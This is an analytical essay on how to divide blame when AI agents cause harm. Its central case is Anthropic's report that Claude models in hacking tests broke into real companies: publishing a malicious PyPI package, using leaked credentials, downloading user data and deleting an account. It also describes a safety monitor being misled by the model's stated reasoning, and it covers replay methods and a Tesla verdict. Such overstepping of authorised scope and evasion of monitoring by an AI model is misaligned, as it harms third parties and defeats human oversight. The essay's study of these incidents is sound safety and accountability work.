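OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. It found that Claude models had also broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, so they did not need to escape. Anthropic at first mainly blamed the error. Six weeks later it called the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning that they had acted in ways their developer did not intend and would not accept. Both explanations depend on how much of an agent's behaviour can be attributed to a false statement by humans that the agent relied on.

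### Four intrusions

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In September, it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened in tests built by Irregular, a firm that evaluates models' hacking abilities. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt did not say which systems were part of the exercise, and the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's products.

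Anthropic considers the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 the most serious. The model planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, expecting its fictional target to install it. When it met the site's protection against automated sign-ups, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it noted that a real upload would be unacceptable, then concluded that the internet was simulated. It also looked for money to buy a phone number, which it needed to open an account. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it, all probably belonging to security firms that scan new software. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database.

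Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the hidden text in four runs, and each time it turned to a real company with nearly the same name as its target. Its reasoning described a real website with real users, but the model assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and, in the run Anthropic studied most closely, deleted a user's account.

An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model then spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real. It found genuine security certificates but also oddities, such as implausibly fast replies, and concluded it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It broke into one company's system and stopped after recognising the company's name.

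The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but a second configuration error, in Anthropic's harness, stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Between those attempts, it broke into an outsider's computer, changed the computer's settings and read one person's private information. In its reasoning, the model only briefly considered that the machines might be unrelated to the test.

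### Was Claude an innocent agent?

In criminal law, an innocent agent is someone who is deceived into carrying out the act of a crime without the knowledge that would make it criminal. The law treats the deceiver as the one who committed the crime. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need it and left it on the mantelpiece, where her young son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, and neither the nurse nor her son had committed a crime.

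Claude also acted on a false story that humans had supplied. But the doctrine requires a deceiver who knows the truth, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. Section 311 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* is a closer match. It makes a person who carelessly gives false information liable for physical harm that results when someone acts on it in "reasonable reliance", including harm to third parties whom the speaker should have expected it to endanger. The section would apply to a hacked database only by analogy. Reasonable reliance is still the right condition to examine, because reliance can start out reasonable and stop being so as contrary evidence builds up.

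A nurse who smelled laudanum in the bottle and gave the dose anyway would not be an innocent agent. Under the rule of wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), American courts treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Mythos 5 came close to meeting this standard. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Anthropic restarted the model from many points in the recorded session and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it settled on the PyPI plan, the model said they might in up to 88% of its answers, but about 180 steps later it said so in roughly 15%.

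Failing to check is less serious than deliberately avoiding the truth, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. In a person, the conduct would look more like recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Even that term applies only loosely to software, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

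The other three models differ from Mythos 5. The research model did test the story, but it misread the results. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real, so its mistake was about permission. It resembles a locksmith hired to test one building's locks who enters another building with the same name, sees the tenants' belongings and carries on because the door opened. Opus 4.6 is the closest to an innocent agent, because it tried to stop and faulty software kept the exercise running, but it never questioned its authority to attack the machines it found.

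Anthropic's prompt described reaching the real internet as impossible but did not forbid it, whereas in the Replit case Lemkin had forbidden something that the agent was able to do. Once the description proved false, the models had no instruction about what to do on the real internet.

### Two causes of the same intrusions

The configuration error passes the but-for test in all four incidents, because no model could have reached an outside company through a closed connection. Each model's decision to attack also passes the test. For example, if Mythos 5 had stopped when it noticed signs of the real internet, nobody would have installed its package. Under the NESS test, the open connection and the model's decision belong to the same sufficient set, along with a prompt that set no limits on where to search.

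The open connection was far from enough to cause an intrusion by itself. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found that six had led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. This figure does not measure how well the models usually behave, because many of the other runs may never have come near an outside system. The low rate is still a reason to look for what else the harmful runs had in common. In three of the four incidents, the model had lost its assigned target or had failed to find the text it was looking for there.

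Anthropic also tested what would have stopped the models, by changing what they saw and letting them continue.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | No clear change in behaviour |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that a server was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the planned route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated one |
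| Research model | Its reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real | It stopped in 100% of re-runs, up from 5.5% |
| Research model | Permission to give up without penalty | It always gave up within four steps of losing its target |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a long-established business | It acted against the target in 67% of re-runs, compared with 69% before |
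| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so the false statement about the internet explains little of what it did. The missing statement about permission explains much more. Both the assumption that it was in a simulation and the lack of a way out affected what the research model did.

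Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. When it was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence raised the share of re-runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside the test in roughly 45% of re-runs either way. If the false belief that the target wasn't real had been driving this behaviour, weakening the belief should have made the behaviour less common. Instead, the model carried on as long as any doubt remained. The humans' mistake created that doubt, but the model's disposition determined how little doubt it needed to continue.

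Another of Anthropic's results is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its reasoning steps. Anthropic treats the gap as a sign of bias. But the separate copies had not seen the earlier part of the session, including the false statement that there was no internet access. A model that has been told this is more likely to mistake a real system for a simulated one. The gap therefore combines the effects of the model's bias and the false briefing.

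Comparisons between models avoid this problem, because every model continues from the same session, containing the same false statement. Mythos 5 declined to go ahead in about 23% of re-runs from the point where it had originally committed to its plan. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined every time, and most of the other models declined more than half the time, so something particular to Mythos 5 evidently affected the outcome. At the corresponding point in the research model's session, however, Opus 5 almost never declined, while the older Opus 4.6 declined in about 85% of re-runs. These tests covered a single step, and each model was continuing a session begun by another, so the results are only a rough guide to how the models would behave from the start.

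A separate incident supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain these actions.

The model's conduct better explains why the Mythos 5 test ended in an attack on outsiders, since most other models would probably have stopped. The configuration error better explains why there were outsiders to attack. Human failures account for more of the Opus 4.6 incident, in which a working exit command might have prevented what followed.

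In all four incidents, the humans also failed to explain in the prompt which systems were in scope. In July, Anthropic thought it likely that Claude would never have gone onto the internet if they had. Adding that explanation would have taken almost no effort, so leaving it out looks careless. But it might not have been enough for Mythos 5, whose session ran to nearly 1,900 actions. A reminder of the scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

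### A human decision behind the misalignment

Anthropic traces part of the fault for Mythos 5's behaviour to a choice by its own staff, although calling the behaviour misaligned can make the fault seem to lie in the software and not with any person. Staff trained two versions of the model. Training for the first included impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Staff suspected that these tasks made the model lazy. They found the second version, trained without them, much easier to use, and released it even though it did slightly worse on alignment tests.

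Anthropic now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In a later experiment, it trained a half-finished version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of alignment exercises. That version averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This supports the claim that training affects the general tendency, but does not establish that the experimental version would have left PyPI alone. Anthropic found no single root cause.

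A claimant could therefore blame the same intrusion on careless test setup or on careless training. Irregular would answer for part of the setup, and Anthropic alone for the training. In July, Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two firms. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. If so, a jury might find both Anthropic and Irregular careless about the connection.

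### Anthropic as judge of its own model

The September assessment is unusual because Anthropic faulted its model even though it could have blamed a human error and shared that blame with an outside contractor. Amazon, which could point to a misconfigured role, had insisted that AI did not cause the Kiro outage. In its July report, Anthropic was closer to Amazon's position, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment and suggesting that the models' belief that they were in a simulation was arguably reasonable.

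Anthropic later admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. Its monitoring software also relied too heavily on the model's writing. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 session, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning presented the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

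In its July report, Anthropic had taken some comfort from the fact that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself. The re-runs undermined this too. When Anthropic replayed the session from the point where the model had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions had the same independent chance of ending the attack, the model would have needed more than 120 actions to have a 50% chance of stopping. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely.

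An admission against a company's interest is usually more credible than an excuse, but this one also benefited Anthropic in some ways. The worst behaviour came from a model that already had successors, and the assessment reports that the newer models do much better. Anthropic also used the findings to argue for a coordinated slowing of frontier AI development, a policy it already supported. After the July report, Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quoted an analyst who joked that Anthropic wanted to look as formidable as OpenAI. A wish for attention is a poor explanation for the September report, which withdrew the July report's most reassuring claims, though it might explain why a company publishes an embarrassing incident.

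Outside critics disagreed about which explanation was right. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos before Anthropic published its re-runs, draws the same lesson from Anthropic's July disclosure as from the Hugging Face attack, which he had called mainly a story about containment. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a blog post from the small technology firm noze, argues that the September assessment contradicts the July explanation. The two accounts do conflict on what the models believed, but not on the configuration error, which Anthropic still calls the "proximate cause" of the incidents. In law, that phrase does not settle which of two factual causes mattered more.

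The larger problem is that Anthropic chose the tests, ran them and used its own models to grade many of the results. It acknowledges that its staff could not check every grade by hand. It has published the full Mythos 5 session so that others can analyse it, and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while assembling records for METR.

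How much the public learns from an outside review depends on the review's terms. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, explains that Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Neither review was about these intrusions, but an investigator who examines how a model was trained could face the same limits on what can be published.

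### What Meta and Google said

Meta and Google had similar incidents in tests run by Irregular, and both gave only explanations much like Anthropic's first one. Meta said in August that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given its Muse Spark model internet access (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The model then exploited a security flaw in another company's systems. Meta's statement does not explain the attack. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement brief and vague, though Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full account after investigating. In a letter about the incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and argued for federal testing standards.

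Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. The model guessed passwords until it got into one company's systems, and used credentials it found in public to enter the other two. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Irregular's explanation that human error had given a fictional company a name that overlapped with a real internet address. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) reports that Google called this "mistaken identity" and said the model "acted appropriately" because it stopped each time it identified the company as real.

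Stopping three times out of three is better evidence than the research model's single stop, but a model that stops only half the time would still stop all three times in one out of eight such sets. Google's explanation also omits what signs Gemini had seen, before it gained access, that the target was real. Anthropic found the worst problems with its own models at that stage.

Irregular told Sabin that the AI developers whose models were involved had received notice in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google said it had not disclosed the intrusions because it did not consider them an example of misalignment. That decision withheld the information outsiders needed to question Google's judgement of the model's behaviour.

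## Replaying an agent's run to test a cause

A court applying the but-for test normally has to imagine what would have happened otherwise. When a coding agent does the damage, investigators can sometimes test this with a counterfactual replay, in which they restore the agent's situation, change one thing, let the agent continue and see whether the outcome changes. Anthropic could test explanations of its models' behaviour because it could restart the models from recorded points in their sessions.

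### How a replay works

In Dana's invented case, an agent wiped a test server after logging in with a borrowed administrator password. To replay the session, investigators would build a copy of the server as it stood that day and give the same model the same messages and tool results up to a chosen step. They would then let the model continue with a password that gives access only to the folder of old builds. They would also replay the session with nothing changed, for comparison.

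*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes five changes an investigator can make at any step: letting the model decide again, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the earlier messages, or switching to another model. These changes help separate different people's contributions. For example, editing the messages tests the effect of the operator's instructions, and switching models tests the developer's contribution. Permissions lie outside the model, so investigators change them in the copied environment, where the server then rejects a command it used to accept.

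A language model chooses its words partly at random. The same starting point can lead to a deletion in one replay and a harmless clean-up in the next, so investigators have to repeat each version many times. This gives them a change in the probability of harm, which a court must then apply to the one run that actually happened.

### Thirty deletions in a hundred

Suppose that investigators replay a deletion 100 times in each of three versions, always restarting from the operator's first request. The figures are invented.

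| Model | Credential | Replays that end in deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Broad | 30 of 100 |
| Original | Narrow | 0 of 100 |
| Different | Broad | 2 of 100 |

The first row is the baseline for the other rows. Comparing them with the real session, in which the deletion happened, would be a mistake because 70 of the 100 unchanged replays also ended without a deletion. The 30% deletion rate means that the operator was somewhat unlucky, but it doesn't rule out the model or the credential as a cause.

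The second row supports the claim that the broad credential was a but-for cause. By itself, a result of 0 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, but investigators can also check why nothing was deleted. If the agent tried to delete the data and the server refused, they have found the mechanism and hardly need the statistics. If the agent never tried, the narrow credential must have changed its plans, and that explanation needs more replays.

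The third row supports the claim that the choice of model mattered. By the same reasoning as in the comparison of Kiro with human engineers, at least 28 of the original's 30 deletions would not have happened with the different model. In general, if harm occurs at a rate p₁ with the conduct in question and p₀ with the alternative, the probability that the conduct made the difference in a harmful run is at least

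(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here that is 28/30, or 93%. The result exceeds one half whenever p₁ is more than twice p₀, which would meet the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". With only 100 replays each, the true rates could plausibly be as close as 22% and 7%, but even then the minimum would be 68%.

This comparison holds only for the model the investigators chose. Another model might delete the data in 45 replays out of 100, which would make the original look safe. The developer could also show that the safer model deleted the data less often because it rarely finished the task.

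The credential made a difference of 30 deletions and the model a difference of 28. These total more than the 30 deletions to be explained because most of the deletions needed both the broad credential and the original model. The Shapley value can divide the 30 by averaging what each cause adds across the two orders in which they can be introduced. If the different model with a narrow credential would never delete anything, introducing the broad credential first adds 2 deletions, and the original model then adds 28. In the opposite order, the model adds none and the credential adds 30. The averages are 16 for the credential and 14 for the model.

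The results also depend on where investigators restart the session. If they restored it just before the deletion command, when the agent had already written out a plan to delete, the original model might go ahead 95 times in 100, and the different model might follow the inherited plan 60 times. Those figures would measure only how likely each model was to stop at the last moment.

### Which step decided the outcome

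A replay can also show where in a session the harm became likely. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, and a support agent obeys it. The agent makes that decision one step before it sends the refund, so the sending step only carries out the decision, even though it looks like the cause. Shah's software goes through the session, makes the model decide again at each step and measures how often the bad outcome follows.

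Repeating an early decision also means repeating every later one, so an irrelevant early step can seem important only because the crucial later step is repeated too. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a fresh decision still measurably changes the outcome, after which the agent is committed.

Shah tested the method on invented models with known answers. In one, harm occurred only if two separate steps both went wrong, and each had a 30% chance of going wrong when rerun. Fixing both steps at their bad values raised the probability of harm from 9% to 100%, a difference of 0.91. The software attributed 0.44 of this to one step and 0.45 to the other, close to the correct equal split. This shows that the calculation works, but Shah has not yet validated it on a real incident, and the demonstrations use simulated tools.

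Some systems that appear to replay an agent's work only predict the result. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replaced individual steps in failed runs and reported that 555 of 1,299 failures could be turned into successes. For 201 of those 555, all programming tasks, they ran the corrected version. For the other 354, from three other sets of tasks, a language model predicted what would have happened. A court should treat those 354 results as expert opinion rather than as experiments.

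Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, added a placebo control that earlier studies lacked. Small agents did office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds and handling product recalls. Thirteen leading models each read the full records of 62 failed runs and, for each run, had to name one step and one replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to its state before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue, doing this five times. For the placebo, they repeated the agent's own action at the same step, and they subtracted the placebo's success rate from the replacement's.

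The placebo matters because an agent often does better on a second try. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps without changing anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. An investigator who changes a permission and sees a single successful replay could easily mistake such a recovery for evidence that the permission caused the failure. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, but the differences among the thirteen models were too small to rank them reliably.

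One failed run shows how several steps can each pass the but-for test. An agent had sent a customer a faulty email just before it finished. Nine of the thirteen models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five under the placebo. Two other models instead made the agent look up an order nine steps earlier, and it then succeeded in three of five, compared with none under the placebo. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a successful repair need not be where the trouble began. Finding a late step that could have prevented the harm therefore does not clear whoever was responsible for an earlier one.

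### Whether the copy behaves like the original

A replay is reliable only to the extent that the restored environment behaves like the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes a reporting standard for anyone who claims that an agent acted because of something in its history. Under this standard, researchers should restore a working state, change only the part of the history in question, and run the agent from there. They should also measure and publish how closely the restored state behaves like the original.

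Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that copies of a run can agree with one another and still differ from the original. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, and used a fixed procedure in place of a language model so that any difference had to come from the environment. Copies restored from the same saved state agreed with one another in all 24 cases. But they departed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

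An investigator who compared the copies only with each other would have found perfect agreement and missed the fault. However, the task's final result was the same in every case, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such small differences change what a model does. Their finding is a reason to require a comparison with the original run, but it does not show that existing replay studies are wrong.

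Investigators may be unable to repeat a run exactly when a developer hosts the model on shared servers. Shah explains that small rounding differences, which depend on how the server groups requests, can change the output even at settings meant to remove randomness. Investigators can repeat a run exactly with a model on their own machine, but with a hosted model they have to compare how often an outcome occurs over many replays.

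### Naming the faulty step from a log

Because replays take a lot of compute, engineers often give the log of a failed run to a language model and ask which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to measure how well this works, using logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

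Later results are better but harder to interpret. *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from 2026, exactly replayed the beginning of successful runs and then inserted one error, which produced 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested three models on 311 of these runs. GPT-4.1 identified the faulty step in 58.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excluded all the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them was "nearly saturated".

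A method can score almost perfectly at finding an agent's error by using clues that a real log would not contain. Xu and Gao trained a simple program that weighs the words in one step at a time, so it cannot check a step against the rest of the run. It still found the inserted error in all 311 runs. In almost all of them, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error. Language models trained on the correct answers scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added more reasoning after the error. Nobody plants the mistake in a real investigation, so a closer test is a set of 55 failures from another collection that agents produced on their own. On these, GPT-4.1 was right 54.5% of the time and a similar word-based program 20%.

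The question may also have no single answer. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined, because of how people had labelled the failures. In their own collection of 596 failures, replay confirmed only 66 in which an action had made success impossible. In the others, the agent had stopped while the task could still be completed. A deletion without a backup resembles the 66, so investigators can expect to find a decisive action, but there may be none when an agent fails to ask for help.

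### An agent's confession

The Replit agent said it had "panicked", and the PocketOS agent said it had not checked whether the live system used the same volume. Both confessions sound like testimony from the only witness.

An agent's explanations of its own actions are weak evidence because the model keeps no private memory between calls of why it acted. When someone asks for an explanation, the harness sends the model the session log, sometimes without the earlier reasoning, and the model writes a plausible continuation. A second copy of the model could read the same log and write the same explanation for an action it had never taken. The explanation is therefore close to another reading of the log, and models make many mistakes when they read logs.

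The wording of a question also affects the answer, and Lemkin's question already contained the accusation. People usually have something to lose by confessing, which is one reason to believe them, but a model loses nothing by admitting fault.

A confession can still suggest what to test. To find out whether the Replit agent acted because its database queries came back empty, investigators could replay the session with queries that return normal records. If deletions fell from, say, 30 in 100 replays to 1 in 100, that would show that the empty results mattered, whether or not "panicked" describes anything that happened inside the model. For PocketOS, they could insert a message stating that the volume also held live data. If the agent deleted the volume just as often, ignorance would be a poor explanation. Investigators could also accuse a restored copy of the agent of something the log shows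 it didn't do, to see how readily it confesses.

The log may be unreliable, as METR's investigators found with the altered transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. An operator who wants usable evidence should send each entry, as it is written, to a separate system where the agent cannot change or delete it.

### An audit based on the NESS test

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines protected records with a formal test of causation in a system intended for groups of agents and robots. Each message carries its sender's digital signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on and a statement of its intended effect. The system then seals the messages in a record so that later changes are detectable.

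After an accident, Audita first discards commands whose effects never reached the harm. It then looks for the smallest sets of messages, or of omissions such as a halt that nobody ordered, that made the difference, and gives each participant a Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility. Finally, it replays the events without each supposed cause to check that the risk falls. Du and Chen prove that their method matches the NESS test in monotone models, roughly those in which adding another cause never prevents the harm. For example, if two robots each send a command that would have been enough to cause the accident, both are causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

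Audita reports breach of duty separately from causation. Unlike a tool that must name a single culprit, it can therefore describe a participant who broke a rule without affecting the outcome, such as the owners who hired the unlicensed pilot of the *Empire Jamaica*.

In tests on agents solving mathematics problems, Audita's average error was between 0.159 and 0.170, depending on the version, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the log. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, Audita never named one, while language models named one every time, even though the instructions offered "NONE" as an answer.

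The test somewhat favored Audita, because Du and Chen defined the correct answers with the same measure of responsibility that the system calculates. The results show that Audita applies this definition accurately, but not that courts should adopt it. Audita's advantage also depended on replay. On the old Who&When logs, which nobody can re-run, a reduced version named the responsible agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly fewer than ordinary language models did. All the evidence comes from simulations.

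The guarantees assume that investigators can re-run the software exactly, that participants influence one another only through the recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. Recent incidents cast doubt on the last two assumptions. OpenAI's agents coordinated on a message board that their operator had not authorised, and the PocketOS agent used a token it found in an unrelated file. If an agent can find a signing key in the same way, a signature proves only which key was used, not who used it. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita missed part of the responsibility but did not assign it to anyone innocent.

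### Records that make a replay possible

An investigator needs more than the conversation between the operator and the agent. Several disputes about the recent incidents persist because nobody has published a particular record.

| Record | What it should include | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, randomness settings and any starting number for the random sequence | Whether a given model tends to delete in this situation |
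| Prompts | The operator's messages, the developer's hidden instructions and the harness version | Whether Grigorev had told Claude Code to leave the live platform alone |
| Tool outputs | Every command and its complete result, with times | Whether the Replit agent's queries really came back empty |
| Permissions | Roles, tokens, approval settings, and who set or approved them | Whether PocketOS had switched off Cursor's approval prompts |
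| Environment | Files, databases, software versions and the state of any random process | Whether PocketOS's test and live systems shared a volume |

No single party is likely to hold all of this. In a case like PocketOS's, the developers have the model and the hidden instructions, the operator has its own files and settings, and the hosting company knows what its servers did. Each may be reluctant to share records that could help the others. The operator also has to save the damaged environment before repairing it, which is hard when customers are waiting for service to return. Saved environments may contain passwords and personal data, so investigators would need to replace these with stand-ins that work the same way in the copy.

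### What a replay cannot settle

A developer may have withdrawn the model by the time a dispute reaches court, and a replay with its successor would test a different agent. Canale and Soulis point out that hosted models also change over time, whereas investigators can keep a fixed copy of a model whose weights are public. Anthropic was able to replay its unreleased research model because it still had the model. A court might have to order other developers to preserve theirs.

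Outside systems also change. Railway has changed its API since the PocketOS deletion, so the same command would now do much less damage. Investigators would have to simulate the old API, and they would need a simulation anyway because they couldn't delete a live database a hundred times. But a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently, as Anthropic's research model did.

Replaying a run can show what an agent would have done after a human refused its request, but not whether the human would have refused, because people cannot be restored to an earlier state. Hindsight makes that second question look easier than it is. In another experiment, Canale and Soulis had models supervise the same failing runs as they unfolded, without knowing how they would end. GPT-6.1 Sol had improved success by 45.2 points when it diagnosed the failures afterwards, but by only 30.6 points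 as a live supervisor. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference, and the experiment did not test human supervisors. Still, an engineer who finds the command that caused a loss in a log afterwards has not shown that a reviewer would have caught it at the time.

A replay also cannot establish who was at fault. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct in their simulated accidents and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. In the invented example, the replays show that a narrow credential would have prevented the deletion and that another model would probably have avoided it. A jury would still have to decide whether a reasonable operator would have used the narrow credential, and whether a reasonable developer would have released a model that deletes the data in 30 of 100 such sessions.

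## Benavides v. Tesla and how people divide blame

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for a fatal crash between George McGee, who was driving a Tesla with Autopilot engaged, and Tesla, which had built the system. McGee had handed part of a task to software and stopped watching it, as an operator of a coding agent might.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts before trial, most of them undisputed. On the night of 25 April 2019, McGee was driving a Model S near his home in Key Largo. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver had to keep watching the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62, which overrode Autopilot's limit but left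 some features running, though the two sides disagreed about which ones.

McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or warn McGee about them. Tesla (2025) said in a post-trial motion that these detections came from a "shadow mode", which gathered data for future features and could not operate the brakes.

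McGee admitted that he could have prevented the crash. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds at that speed. He also knew that stopping at signs was his job, not the car's.

The evidence against Tesla concerned what the company had allowed. Its manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on a two-lane county road like this one. The car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months McGee had owned it. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla had a record of this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

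### What the jury decided

The jury found that the car had a defect that was a "legal cause of damage" to the victims (Gitlin, *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict*, 2025). It also found that McGee's negligence was a legal cause, and assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025). *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (Marquette University Law School, 2025) confirms these percentages.

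Both findings can be true under Florida's standard jury instructions. A defect is a legal cause if it contributes substantially to the loss, so that one can reasonably say the loss would not have happened without it. It need not be the only cause and can combine with another person's act. This is the but-for test plus a requirement that the contribution be substantial.

The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's 33% share was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate victims. According to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025), McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share. Florida juries can assign fault to someone who is not being sued, and defendants there generally pay only for their own percentage, so Tesla does not owe the other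 $86.4 million.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, the attorneys general of all three states asked that court to reverse the judgment or reduce the punitive award (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

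The division of fault also affects the dispute over punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) emphasises that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Tesla argues that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes after subtracting McGee's share, or about $128 million. A cap based on the full $129 million would be $387 million, which would leave the $200 million award intact. McGee's 67% share of the fault could save Tesla about $72 million in punitive damages, as well as most of the compensation.

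### Why the driver did not supersede the design

Tesla mainly argued that McGee was the sole cause. Nobody disputed that he was a cause, but his carelessness could relieve Tesla of liability only if the design had made no difference or if his conduct was not a risk Tesla should have guarded against.

The second argument was weak. The victims' side alleged three design defects: the car had no "geofence" to stop drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, it checked attention through the steering wheel instead of with a camera, and it did not brake for obstacles outside its lane. Better attention monitoring would have protected against inattentive drivers, so inattention cannot easily excuse its absence. The same rule made the decorator liable for the theft after he left a door unlocked. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), the victims' lawyers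 argued that McGee's reliance on Autopilot would have to be "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre" to release Tesla. Another lapse of attention after 23 strikeouts did not meet that standard.

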